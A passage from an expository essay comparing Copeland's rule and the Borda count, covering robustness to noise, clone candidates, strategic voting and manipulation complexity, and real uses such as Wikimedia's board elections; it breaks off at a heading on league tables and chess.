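Because the two rules share a limit, ignoring margins doesn't have to give a worse guarantee than adding them up. Margins may still contain useful information, and one rule may still do better than the other in a typical election. Each rule has different bad elections, and the limits don't measure how common those are. Copeland's rule comes close to its limit only when there is a cycle, which is an advantage wherever cycles are rare.

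The metric results favor Copeland's rule more clearly. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) applies the two-step argument to noisy votes based on distance, and Alipour and Goyal report that Copeland's rule still beats the Borda count. Which model to trust depends on whether distance describes what voters care about well. It may do so for candidates on a political spectrum, but that is harder to defend for a list of unrelated projects.

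Actual contests can turn out much better than the worst case. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* examined the Eurovision Song Contest and the Formula One championship, which both award points by position. The winner was usually the competitor with the lowest worst-case loss, given the rankings. Neither contest uses the Borda count's equally spaced points, so this is only indirect evidence about that rule.

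Alipour and Goyal also point out a problem with their own measure, which is that distortion is a ratio, while voters in the model respond to differences in utility. If everyone values X at 0.01 and W at 0.001, X is ten times better, yet at β = 5 it would get only about 51 percent of the vote. Electing W would count as a tenfold loss even though nobody would mind much. In the rounding example, only about 5 percent of voters care much about the result, so even the best candidate has an average utility below 0.05. A rule that does badly there has very high distortion, but the average voter loses very little utility.

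## Checking whether noise changes the result

Alipour and Goyal's limits apply to very large electorates, where random errors mostly average out. With a few hundred ballots, chance can decide a close contest. A single vote can then shift a whole Copeland point, but it shifts only one Borda point out of a total that may be in the hundreds.

### How many voters a close contest needs

Suppose a share *p* of a large population prefers A to B, where *p* is more than half, and a pollster asks *n* of them at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations can stray from its expected value, gives:

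chance that A fails to win the sample ≤ e^(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²)

To keep that chance below 5 percent, the pollster needs:

*n* ≥ ln(20) / (2(*p* − ½)²), or about 1.5/(*p* − ½)²

This comes to about 15,000 voters for a 51–49 split and 150 for a 60–40 split. The inequality is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 and 65. By either method, detecting a lead one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many voters.

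Getting every contest right takes more voters. With ten candidates there are 45 contests, so the chance of error in each has to be 45 times smaller to keep the chance of any error below 5 percent. The number of voters needed rises to about 34,000 if every contest is 51–49 and 340 if every contest is 60–40.

A similar formula works for ballots already collected. If the population were evenly split between two candidates, the probability that a given one would win a sample of *n* voters by *M* votes or more is at most e^(−*M*²/2*n*). This probability is below 5 percent when *M* is more than about 2.45 times the square root of *n*, which means a margin of 25 votes among 100 voters or 245 among 10,000. Fishburn's example has nine voters, so the margin would have to be more than 7 votes. His largest is 5, so if the nine were a sample, none of the ten contests would be settled at this level.

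### Each rule has its own close calls

It would be easy to conclude that the Borda count always copes better with sampling error. The 51–49 example supports that view, but a similar population with a 66–34 split does the opposite:

| | 51% A > B > C, 49% B > C > A | 66% A > B > C, 34% B > C > A |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland winner | A | A |
| Chance that 100 random voters elect someone else | 46% | under 0.1% |
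| Borda winner | B | B |
| Chance that 100 random voters elect someone else | about 0.1% | 46% |

In both populations, Copeland's rule elects A if the first group makes up more than half of the sample, and the Borda count elects A if that group makes up more than two-thirds. A 51 percent share is close to the first threshold, and a 66 percent share is close to the second. Borda scores change gradually, but the winner still changes abruptly when two scores cross.

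Copeland's rule has more places where a small error can matter, because every pairwise contest has its own threshold. Many of these errors are harmless, though, because a contest between two candidates who are far behind usually doesn't affect who wins.

### Errors that more voters don't fix

Sampling error shrinks as the number of voters grows, but other errors may not. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues studied a system that predicts people's votes instead of asking for them each time. They worked with a nonprofit that decides which organization receives each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 pairwise comparisons. A model of each person's preferences then predicted how that person would rank hundreds of possible recipients, and a voting rule combined the predictions. The models got about 90 percent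 of pairwise comparisons right.

Kahng and colleagues wanted a rule that would usually give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They assumed that each voter has their own true ranking and that the prediction is a random distortion of it, following the Mallows model. The model has a noise level φ between 0 and 1, and it produces a ranking like this:

1. For each pair of candidates, keep the voter's true order with probability 1/(1 + φ), and otherwise reverse it.
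2. If the results form a cycle, start again.

Discarding the cycles makes the model more accurate for candidates who are far apart on the true ballot. With three candidates and φ = ¼, it orders adjacent candidates correctly 80 percent of the time, and the first and last candidates 91 percent of the time.

That difference can reverse a majority. Suppose 55 percent of voters rank A > B > C and 45 percent rank B > C > A. With φ = ¼, the expected results are:

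| Contest | True votes | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 48–52 |
| A against C | 55–45 | 59–41 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 80–20 |

A's supporters rank B second, so the model wrongly switches 20 percent of them, or 11 votes, to B. B's supporters rank A last, so it switches only about 4 of their votes to A. B gains 7 votes overall and becomes the Condorcet winner. This mistake becomes more likely as the electorate grows, and with about 3,300 voters, B beats A in the predictions at least 95 percent of the time.

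The Borda count keeps the same order in this example. Per 100 voters, the true scores are 145 for B, 110 for A and 45 for C, and the expected predicted scores are 132, 107 and 61. With three candidates, this kind of error shrinks every gap between expected Borda scores by the same proportion. With more candidates, the gaps shrink slightly unevenly, which can reverse a small lead.

Kahng and colleagues proved a general version of each result. The Borda count version assumes that, more than half the time, the models correctly order two candidates that are *κ* places apart. If X's average true Borda score exceeds Y's by at least a certain multiple of *κ* log *κ*, the chance that the predictions don't put X ahead falls exponentially with the number of voters.

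Their negative result covers every rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever these form a complete ranking without cycles or ties, including Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method. For any φ strictly between 0 and 1 and any number of candidates, three or more, there are large electorates in which every true margin is a substantial share of the vote, yet the predictions almost certainly produce a different ranking from the true votes. The proof uses two groups like those in the 55–45 example.

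This is a good reason to prefer the Borda count for predicted votes, but it doesn't show how often Copeland's rule would fail. The positive theorem requires a clear Borda lead, while the negative one describes electorates constructed so that noise changes the result. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the two theorems aren't directly comparable, because they measure leads differently. Their simulations, with 100 voters and 40 candidates, tested only the Borda count, whose errors quickly became rarer as the true difference in scores grew.

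### When there is one true ranking

Copeland's rule fares much better if all the voters are trying to judge the same thing. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, also used the Mallows model, but with a single correct ranking behind every ballot. They asked how many votes a rule needs to recover the whole ranking with an error probability of at most ε.

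For Copeland's rule and the other rules that follow pairwise majorities, the number of ballots needed grows in proportion to ln(*m*/ε), where *m* is the number of candidates. Each ballot has a better-than-even chance of ordering any given pair correctly, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a majority gets the pair wrong. Adding these limits over all pairs gives a limit on the chance of any mistake.

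If the model orders each pair correctly with probability 0.6 and then discards votes that contain cycles, about 340 votes are enough to recover a ranking of ten candidates with 95 percent confidence. Ranking a hundred candidates takes only about 575 votes, even though there are 110 times as many pairs. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the number of votes needed grows at least logarithmically with the number of candidates under any rule, and that Kemeny's rule needs the fewest.

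For the Borda count, they proved that a number of votes proportional to *m*² ln(*m*/ε) is enough, though it may need fewer. Plurality needs exponentially many, because it ranks even the worst candidates by first-place votes alone. At the same noise level with 100 candidates, the second-worst candidate comes first on fewer than one ballot in 500 quadrillion.

These results are compatible with those of Kahng and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions about disagreement. If there is one true ranking, each ballot is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly, so more votes make the majority more reliable. When voters really disagree, errors on one side of a contest can be more common than errors on the other, and more votes don't remove the imbalance. The papers also have different goals. Copeland's rule "fails" in the 55–45 example because it elects B instead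 of the candidate it would have elected from the true ballots. That doesn't make B a bad choice, and the Borda count would have elected B from the true ballots too.

The Mallows model may be wrong. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah looked for a rule that recovers the correct ranking under any reasonable kind of noise, given enough votes. They proposed picking the ranking that appears most often among the votes. This rule is hard to use with ten candidates, because there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings and most of them may never appear.

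### Choosing which comparisons to make

Asking people for one comparison at a time can take less effort than collecting full rankings, and each answer can help in choosing the next pair. Computer scientists call this the dueling bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each pair, one candidate has a fixed but unknown probability of beating the other in a comparison, and the candidate more likely to win counts as the pair's winner.

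Finding a Borda winner this way is fairly simple. If each candidate is compared with randomly chosen opponents, its share of wins estimates its Borda score. If the best candidate's true share exceeds every other candidate's by at least *γ*, then by Hoeffding's inequality, 2 ln(*m*/ε)/*γ*² comparisons per candidate are enough to keep the chance of error at or below ε. The total number of comparisons grows a little faster than the number of candidates.

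The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how close the Borda scores and pairwise contests are. In the 51–49 population, this method needs about 450 comparisons to identify B as the Borda winner with 95 percent confidence, and about 37,000 to confirm that A wins both of its pairwise contests. In the 66–34 population, it needs about 246,000 comparisons to identify the Borda winner and about 150 to identify the Copeland winner.

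Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, designed two algorithms that look for a Copeland winner without having to settle every contest. One application is choosing between versions of a search engine, where each comparison is a live test and poor versions give users worse results. They measured this harm as regret. Each comparison adds the amounts by which the two candidates' Copeland scores, as shares of the maximum possible score, fall short of the best candidate's.

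The first algorithm, Copeland Confidence Bound, keeps a high and a low estimate of the probability that each candidate beats each other candidate. It picks a candidate that could still be a Copeland winner and compares it with the opponent most likely to rule it out. To rule out a candidate, the algorithm needs to find only one more loss than a Copeland winner has, so it can ignore the candidate's other contests.

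The second, Scalable Copeland Bandits, picks a random opponent for a candidate and compares the two repeatedly until one is clearly ahead. It does this with enough opponents to estimate the candidate's Copeland score. This can waste comparisons when two weak candidates are almost evenly matched, but it works better when there are very many candidates.

Earlier algorithms that did not assume a Condorcet winner existed had regret of order *m*² log *T* after *T* comparisons. The first new algorithm reduces this to *m*² + *m* log *T*, and the second to *m* log *m* log *T*. Both limits assume that no contest is exactly even and that there are few Copeland winners, each with few losses. In simulations, the first did best with five search-engine versions, and the second did much better with 500 artificial candidates.

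These formulas leave out how close the contests are. As with ordinary polling, halving a candidate's lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The first algorithm avoids some of these extra comparisons because its limit depends only on the contests that matter for finding a winner. In the search-engine data, a limit based on the closest contest overall would have been tens of thousands of times higher on average.

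Later work showed how much room was left for improvement. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) proved that regret has to grow at least in proportion to log *T* for any algorithm that reliably performs well. Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences*, studied the number of comparisons needed to name a Copeland winner with a chance of error of at most ε. If every pairwise probability is more than Δ away from one-half, the worst case is of order:

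(*m*²/Δ²) × ln(1/ε)

Doubling the number of candidates therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed in the worst case. The lower figures from Zoghi and colleagues are consistent with this, because the worst cases are those where even the Copeland winner beats only about half of the others. Bengs and colleagues also gave an algorithm that comes close to the worst-case limit and allows people to say they have no preference. When the candidates' true pairwise results are transitive, a version of it needs only about *m* log *m* comparisons.

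An approximate answer can require far fewer comparisons. Landemore (2014) and co-authors, who worked on a public consultation about Finland's off-road traffic law, showed how to find an approximate Borda or Condorcet winner when there are as many ideas as participants. The number of comparisons each person must make grows only with the logarithm of the number of ideas.

Choosing pairs well also helps when the aim is to score every item. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated noisy comparisons of 100 items. Comparing every pair once took 4,950 comparisons and produced scores that correlated with the true values at about 0.96. A Swiss-style tournament that favored pairs with uncertain results did slightly better with about 550 comparisons. The paper's "Copeland" methods are named for their schedule of comparing every pair,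 not for Copeland's rule.

### Resampling the ballots

The simplest check on a finished election is to draw *n* ballots at random from the *n* cast, putting each one back before drawing the next, and find the winner. Some ballots will appear several times and others not at all. Repeating this a thousand times or more shows how often each candidate wins. For 100 ballots split 51–49 or 66–34, the results would match the percentages in the earlier table. If each person made many comparisons, it's better to resample people than single comparisons, because one person's answers are likely to share quirks.

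The 2022 race for Alaska's House District 6 shows that noise in a real election can often change the Borda winner while almost never changing the Copeland winner. In resamples of the ballots, Sarah Vance's 608-vote margin over Louis Flora would have a standard deviation of less than 100 votes, so Vance would be the Copeland winner practically every time. Flora's 92.5-point lead under the averaged Borda count would have a standard deviation of roughly 130 to 195 points, based on the published counts, so Vance would overtake Flora in about a quarter to a third of the resamples.

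Resampling would reverse Donovan Richards's narrow win over Elizabeth Crowley in the Queens primary less than 1 percent of the time. This shows how much the outcome depends on who turned up to vote. It doesn't put the legal result in doubt, because public elections aren't random samples.

### Counting the swaps

Another check is to count the fewest swaps of neighboring candidates on voters' ballots that would change the winner. This requires no assumptions about how errors arise, but it finds the most damaging errors rather than the most likely ones.

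In the 51–49 example, two swaps make B the Copeland winner, while making A the Borda winner takes 32. With a 66–34 split, changing the Copeland winner takes 17 swaps and changing the Borda winner takes two. In Fishburn's nine-voter example, changing either rule's winner takes two swaps. Under Copeland's rule, both swaps can be on the same ballot. If one of the three voters who rank E > D > A > C > B moves A to the top, A becomes the Condorcet winner.

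A quick first check is to look for contests whose reversal would change the Copeland winner. Reversing a contest with margin *M* takes more than *M*/2 voters, so 25 voters could have broken Oakland's cycle by reversing Pecolia Manigo's 48-vote win over Mike Hutchinson.

### Comparing rules by their consistency

If a group hasn't settled on a rule, it can test which one gives the most stable results. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, proposed this method:

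1. Split the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each rule to both groups and count the pairs of candidates that the two rankings put in opposite orders. A pair tied in either ranking counts as half a disagreement.
3. Repeat with new splits and choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

A rule that always returned the same ranking would pass this test perfectly, so the group first has to limit the choice to rules it finds acceptable. For example, if it wants a Condorcet winner to always win, it can consider only rules that guarantee this.

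Berker and colleagues tried the method on 25 American city elections held from 2008 to 2012, with 4 to 25 candidates and between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave identical rankings in both halves of every split they tried, but it wasn't always the same rule. Instant-runoff voting, which the cities used, was the least consistent rule in some of the elections. They had already left out ten elections in which every rule was perfectly consistent, so the rules were more consistent across the full data than in these 25 elections.

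On other data, different rules were the most consistent. For reviews of proposals to use a radio telescope, where each reviewer ranked only ten of more than 1,600 proposals, the Borda count was among the most consistent rules. Kemeny's rule did notably worse, perhaps partly because the computer had to stop searching for the best Kemeny ranking after 15 minutes. For Formula One races, the sport's recent points systems were more consistent than the Borda count. Berker and colleagues don't mention testing Copeland's rule, so anyone considering it would have to run the comparison themselves.

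If the rule is chosen using the same ballots it will count, voters who move a candidate up may cause the method to switch to a rule that ranks that candidate lower. This can happen even when none of the rules, used alone, would lower a candidate whom voters had moved up. Berker and colleagues found that this was rare in most of their tests with ten or more candidates. Using ballots from earlier elections avoids the problem and prevents anyone from choosing a rule because of who it would elect.

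A consistent result can also be wrong. In the 55–45 example with predicted votes, B would beat A in both halves of a large electorate and in nearly every resample, even though the true majority prefers A. Finding this error requires some accurate ballots to compare with the predictions. If there are only a few, another option is to add errors to them at the prediction model's measured error rate and see whether the winner changes.

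## Guarding against duplicate candidates and strategic voting

Noise can distort a result, and people can also distort it deliberately by nominating extra candidates or casting ballots that don't match their real preferences. Copeland's rule and the Borda count are both vulnerable to this, but in different elections.

### Adding copies of a candidate

At age 12, the economist Nicolaus Tideman ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to split her vote. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. Tideman (1987) tells this story in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* to introduce a test of whether a voting rule is immune to such tricks.

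A group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Voters can disagree about the order within the group. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes whether the winner comes from the group or which candidate outside the group wins.

The Borda count fails this test in the 51–49 example, where 51 voters rank A > B > C and 49 rank B > C > A. C is a clone of B, and as shown earlier, adding C changes the winner from A to B. Each clone that all voters rank just below B gives B a point from every ballot, but gives A a point only from voters who prefer A to B. These ballots are the worst case described earlier, in which A loses if its share of first choices is below (*m* − 1)/*m*. With nine clones of B, there are 11 candidates, and B wins even if 90 percent of voters rank A first.

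The trick works this well only if voters agree that B is better than its clones, so a faction would do best to nominate obviously worse versions of its own proposal. If voters split evenly over how to rank B and its clones, A wins whenever a majority prefers A, as it would without the clones.

Copeland's rule is much harder to exploit when there is a Condorcet winner. That candidate also beats any copies of its rivals, and if someone copies the Condorcet winner, each copy beats everyone outside the group, so one of them wins. The rule fails the test when there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three tie. Now replace B with three clones:

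- Voter 1: A > B₁ > B₂ > B₃ > C
- Voter 2: B₂ > B₃ > B₁ > C > A
- Voter 3: C > A > B₃ > B₁ > B₂

A beats all three clones and has 3 points. The clones form a cycle among themselves, so each beats one other clone as well as C and has 2 points. C beats only A and has 1 point. A wins alone, and C drops from a tie for first place to last, although it still beats A. A's supporters had the most to gain from nominating copies of B, because A beats B. In this example, the Borda count also turns a three-way tie into a win for A, with 7 points to 6 for each clone and 5 for C.

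Candidates can sometimes gain from their own copies too. In Fishburn's nine-voter example, B has three wins and A has two. If every voter ranked two copies of A just below A, A would have four wins and overtake B. But E beats A and would also beat both copies, so E would tie with A at four wins.

### Pairwise rules that pass the test

Ranked pairs, the Schulze method and Split Cycle are independent of clones, at least when no margins are tied. They compare the sizes of wins instead of counting wins or adding up margins, so repeating a contest with a copy of the same opponent gives nobody an advantage.

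Tideman introduced ranked pairs in the same paper, but his proof that it is independent of clones covered only elections with no pairwise ties and no coincidentally equal margins. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) covered the remaining cases by adding a tie-breaking rule. *Split Cycle* (2020) points out that this version doesn't treat all voters alike, because it uses one voter's ballot to break ties. Tideman suggested fixing this by counting as a winner any candidate who would win if some voter's ballot were used to break ties.

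Kemeny's rule fails the test. Minimax passes when clones come in pairs but can fail when there are three or more. In Darlington's village election, every voter ranked D, the candidate who wanted more time, either first or last, so the candidates for the three park sites were clones. Any one of them running alone against D would have won by 303 to 302. With all three running, each loses to another by about 200 votes, so minimax elects D, whose largest loss is by one vote.

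Another option is to find the clones, hold a contest among them, and keep only the winner before applying the group's preferred rule. Tideman found this unsatisfying because a tiny change in the ballots can abruptly change the result. If even one voter ranks somebody between two clones, they no longer count as clones. I think the objection is weaker if an organizer can recognize duplicates without looking at the ballots and merge them before the vote, for example when two people have submitted the same proposal.

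If several clones tie for first place with another candidate, drawing lots to break the tie gives the clones more chances to win. Tideman's solution is to pick a voter at random and elect whichever tied candidate that voter ranks highest.

### Candidates who are almost clones

Exact clones are rare in large elections. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) found none in 1,070 Scottish council elections, even though parties often ran several candidates. But near-clones were common. In 664 pairs of candidates, at least 80 percent of voters with complete rankings placed the two next to each other, and 99.4 percent of these pairs were from the same party.

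Exact clones were much more common in a set of 2,581 small votes, in which five people ranked four statements that an AI model had written to reflect the group's opinions. At least one pair of statements were clones in 36.5 percent of these votes, compared with the 17.3 percent expected from random rankings.

Delemazure checked how often removing one of a pair of clones or near-clones left a rule's result unchanged. If the removed candidate had won, the result counted as unchanged only if its partner won instead.

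| Pairs tested | Ranked pairs | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Near-clones in Scottish elections | 94% | 84% |
| Near-clones among AI-written statements | 83% | 71% |
| Exact clones among AI-written statements | 100% | 91% |

Ranked pairs did better but wasn't perfect. No rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates can guarantee that the withdrawal of one near-clone won't affect whether either of them wins. Suppose 50 voters rank A > B > C, 50 rank C > B > A, and one ranks A > C > B. A and B are adjacent on every ballot but one, and A is the Condorcet winner. If A withdraws, C beats B by 51 to 50, so B doesn't inherit A's win.

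The study didn't include Copeland's rule. But when an election has a Condorcet winner, removing any losing candidate doesn't change the Copeland winner, and most of the Scottish elections probably had a Condorcet winner.

### Burying a rival

Voters can also help their favorite by ranking its strongest rival lower than they really would, a tactic known as burying. In the 51–49 example, B wins the honest Borda count. If the 51 voters who prefer A change their ballots to A > C > B, the scores become:

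- A: 102
- C: 100
- B: 98

A wins narrowly. The plan works only if at least 48 of the 51 take part, and it could easily backfire. If three of the other 49 voters moved C above B, C would win with 103 points, and the 51 would end up with the candidate they like least. Those three would have a reason to do it, since they prefer C to A.

Under Copeland's rule, A had already won, so the 51 voters had no reason to lie. The other 49 couldn't change the result either, because they already ranked A last.

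That is an advantage of having a majority's first choice as the winner, and it doesn't extend to every Copeland election. Suppose 100 voters have these preferences:

- 45 voters: A > B > C
- 35 voters: B > A > C
- 20 voters: C > B > A

B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 80 to 20, so both rules elect B. If the first group buries B below C, C beats B by 65 to 35. A still beats C and B still beats A, so the candidates form a cycle with one win each. Breaking the tie by Borda count or by smallest defeat elects A.

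Burying takes fewer voters under the Borda count, where 11 are enough to put A ahead. Copeland's rule needs 31 with the Borda tie-break and 36 with the smallest-defeat tie-break. If B's 35 supporters respond by burying A, C beats both A and B and wins under either rule, even though C is the last choice of 80 of the 100 voters.

A single voter can sometimes manipulate Copeland's rule, even when no tie-break is involved. In Fishburn's nine-voter example, one of the three voters who rank E > D > A > C > B can make A the Condorcet winner by moving A to the top. That voter then gets their third choice instead of B, their last.

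Some vulnerability to strategic voting is unavoidable. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule always picks one winner without using chance, and at least three candidates can win, then either one voter dictates the result or a voter can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences.

### Working out how to lie

Even when a useful lie exists, it may be hard to find. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, asked how quickly a voter who knows everyone else's ballots could find one. For both Copeland's rule and the Borda count, this simple method works:

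1. Put the candidate you want to elect at the top of your ballot.
2. Fill the next place with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking that candidate.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If nobody can safely take the next place, no ballot will work.

The method works because ranking a candidate higher can only help that candidate's own score. This isn't true of second-order Copeland, which breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate has beaten. Moving X up might give X another win, which also helps every tied candidate who has beaten X. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful lie under this version is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to stay fast as elections get larger.

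Ordinary Copeland voting can be computationally hard for two voters to manipulate by coordinating false rankings. The result depends on α, the points each candidate gets for a tie. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008), in *Copeland Voting*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for every fraction α between 0 and 1 except ½. Changing a win into a tie takes 1 − α points from the winner and gives α to the loser, and the proofs depend on which amount is larger. At ½, the usual value, the two are equal. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) reports that two-voter manipulation is also NP-complete for α = 0 and α = 1, and for the Borda count, but still lists no proof for Copeland's rule at ½.

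One hardness result for a single voter includes the case where a tie scores ½. If the voter knows most of each ballot but is missing up to ten pairwise preferences on each, it is hard to find a lie that works however those gaps are filled. This seems closer to real life, where people rarely know exactly how everyone else has voted.

A rule that is independent of clones, such as the Schulze method, can still be easy to manipulate. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) proved that a group of any size can quickly work out how to vote strategically under this method, as long as each person has one vote.

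### Bribery and control

In the paper that introduced α, Faliszewski and colleagues also study outsiders who try to change an election. In bribery, someone chooses a limited number of voters and rewrites their ballots. In control, an organizer adds, removes or divides up the candidates or voters. The briber or organizer may aim to elect a particular candidate or stop one from winning.

| Task under Copeland's rule | α = 0 or 1 | α between 0 and 1, including ½ |
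|---|---|---|
| Elect or block a candidate by bribery | Hard | Hard |
| Elect a candidate by adding any number of others from a list | Easy | Hard |
| Elect a candidate by any other type of control studied | Hard | Hard |
| Block a candidate by changing who runs | Easy | Easy |

"Hard" means NP-hard, and "easy" means that a fast method exists. Copeland's rule with half a point for ties was the first natural voting rule with an easy winner calculation to be proved resistant to every standard type of control aimed at electing a particular candidate.

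Adding candidates to block a candidate X is easier than adding them to elect one, because blocking X takes only one rival with a higher score. An organizer can choose a rival Y and add everyone against whom Y does better than X. Each addition changes the gap between X and Y by a fixed amount, so the organizer doesn't need to try different combinations. To elect a particular candidate, the organizer has to keep that candidate ahead of everyone, including the added candidates.

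Bribery can also be easier to plan if the briber can pay to change individual pairwise preferences and voters don't need consistent rankings. Planning is then easy for every α if the goal is to block a candidate, and for α = 0 and α = 1 if the goal is to elect one.

NP-hardness means only that nobody knows a method that is fast in every possible election. Typical elections may still be easy to manipulate, so these results don't guarantee security. With five candidates, there are only 120 possible ballots, and a lone voter with a computer could try them all. Faliszewski and colleagues also showed that many of the control problems become manageable when the number of candidates or voters is small.

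They defended worst-case results as a necessary first step, since there is no point in asking how often a problem is hard if it is always easy. They also objected that the typical-case studies available in 2008 relied on particular assumptions about voters or on unproven mathematics. This is a fair defense of the research, but hardness still gives little protection to a committee choosing among five proposals.

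### How often lying could work

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, compared rules by how often some group of voters could get a result they all prefer by lying. In the model, each voter submits one particular ranking with probability θ and a random ranking otherwise. As the electorate grows, such a group almost always exists when θ is below a certain threshold and almost never exists when θ is above it. Lower thresholds are therefore better:

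| Rule | Threshold with 5 candidates | Threshold with 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality | 23% | 29% |
| Copeland's rule | 25% | 25% |
| Borda count | 50% | 73% |

Let W be the candidate at the top of the common ranking and D the one just below. Only voters who prefer D to W have a reason to lie to elect D. Under Copeland's rule, they can't stop W from winning if, for every other candidate E, more than half of all voters rank W above both D and E, because those voters stay honest and W keeps all its wins. The voters with the common ranking, a fraction θ of the total, all rank W above both, as do a third of the others, so W still wins when θ + (1 − θ)/3 is more than ½, or θ is more than ¼. When θ is below ¼, the liars can make W lose to everyone except D and, with at least five candidates, give D the highest score outright.

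Under the Borda count, a voter with the common ranking gives W only one more point than D. The other voters divide evenly between W and D, and honest supporters of W give it an average lead of (*m* + 1)/3 points, where *m* is the number of candidates. D's supporters can each give D a lead of *m* − 1 points by ranking D first and W last. D then overtakes W if θ, the share of voters with the common ranking, is below (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1). This threshold rises with *m* because D's supporters can rank W below more candidates.

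The model is very simple, but Durand found that it predicted the order of most rules well in data from Netflix and from ranked elections collected by FairVote, an American voting-reform group. The actual rates of vulnerability differed greatly between the two data sets.

Copeland's rule would have been safe from strategic voting in at least 228 of Fox and Bruyns's 421 American elections, or 54 percent, because a majority of voters in each of those 228 had the same first choice. No group could have gained by lying, since the majority already had its favorite and its ballots alone were enough for that candidate to win every pairwise contest. The Borda count doesn't give a majority this protection. If 51 voters rank A > B > C and 49 rank B > A > C, A wins by 151 points to 149, but B wins if three of the 49 move A to the bottom.

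These comparisons count an election as vulnerable even if successful lying would require a huge, perfectly informed group and no response from the other side. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) instead measured one voter's gain from lying by asking how many extra copies of that voter's honest ballot it would take to get a result at least as good as the voter's best lie would.

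By this measure, the Borda count does much better. In the worst case, a lie is worth *m* − 2 extra honest votes, however many people vote. Suppose a lie would elect X. The dishonest ballot gives X at most *m* − 1 more points than any candidate the voter likes less, while the honest ballot gives X at least one more. Each extra copy of the honest ballot adds at least one point to that difference, so *m* − 2 copies are enough to keep those candidates from winning.

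Under any rule that uses only who beat whom and treats all candidates alike, a lie can be worth at least *n* − 2 honest votes in the worst case, where *n* is the number of voters. With four candidates and 1,001 voters, a lie could be worth at least 999 honest votes under Copeland's rule but no more than two under the Borda count. Using margins doesn't fully solve the problem, because every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner and treats voters alike has a worst case of at least (*n* − 1)/2. Berker and colleagues also proved that no rule that treats voters alike and gives every candidate some chance of winning can guarantee a limit below *m* − 2 for electorates of every size, where *m* is the number of candidates.

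In Fishburn's example, the lie that elects A is worth three honest votes. Adding two voters who rank E > D > A > C > B would leave B the winner, but adding three would elect E. The worst case under Copeland's rule is so much higher because one ballot can reverse several close contests, while extra honest ballots may have to overcome large margins. In a large electorate, though, there will rarely be even one contest close enough for a single ballot to reverse.

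## Using pairwise rules in elections, tournaments and benchmarks

Organizations that have used Copeland's rule on ballots are surprisingly hard to find. Figure skating came close with the one-by-one rule described earlier, but in 2004 it switched to a system that adds up points. Most other users of pairwise rules either count match results instead of votes or choose a rule that takes margins into account.

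### Wikimedia's board elections

Textbooks often give the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as an example of Copeland's rule in use, apparently by mistake. According to Moravian University's *Copeland’s Method (Pairwise Comparisons)*, the foundation elects its Board of Trustees by a variation of the rule. But in May 2008 Wikimedia adopted the Schulze method, which uses the sizes of wins, and it held its first election under it in June. By 2025 it had switched to the single transferable vote, as The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported.

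The mistake may come from the way people presented the 2008 results. The Signpost's *Ting Chen wins 2008 Board Election* (2008) lists the 15 candidates by number of pairwise wins, next to the share of votes each received across all its contests. Seven of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Candidate | Pairwise wins | Share of pairwise votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ting Chen | 14 | 66.78% |
| Jussi-Ville Heiskanen | 8 | 52.27% |
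| Ryan Postlethwaite | 8 | 51.03% |
| Steve Smith | 7 | 50.73% |
| Ray Saintonge | 7 | 50.81% |
| Matthew Bisanz | 3 | 38.90% |
| Kurt Weber | 2 | 39.64% |

Chen beat all 14 rivals head to head, each of the closest two by 56 to 44 percent. Copeland's rule, the Schulze method and every other rule that elects the Condorcet winner would have chosen Chen, so the outcome can't show which of them Wikimedia used.

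The candidates in sixth to ninth place formed a cycle. The top five candidates had 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 wins, and the bottom six had 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each of these 11 beat everyone listed below them. The four in the cycle all beat the bottom six and had 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins against one another. None of them beat the other three, so their order depended on how a rule resolves cycles. When two candidates had equal wins, The Signpost put the winner of their head-to-head contest first.

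The share of pairwise votes is close to a Borda score, but not identical if voters leave candidates tied. Ranking the candidates by this share would have changed the order of only two of the 105 pairs, putting Saintonge above Smith and Weber above Bisanz.

The Schulze method is easier to find in use. The software projects Debian and Gentoo have adopted it, as have the Pirate Parties of Sweden and Germany.

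### League tables and chess

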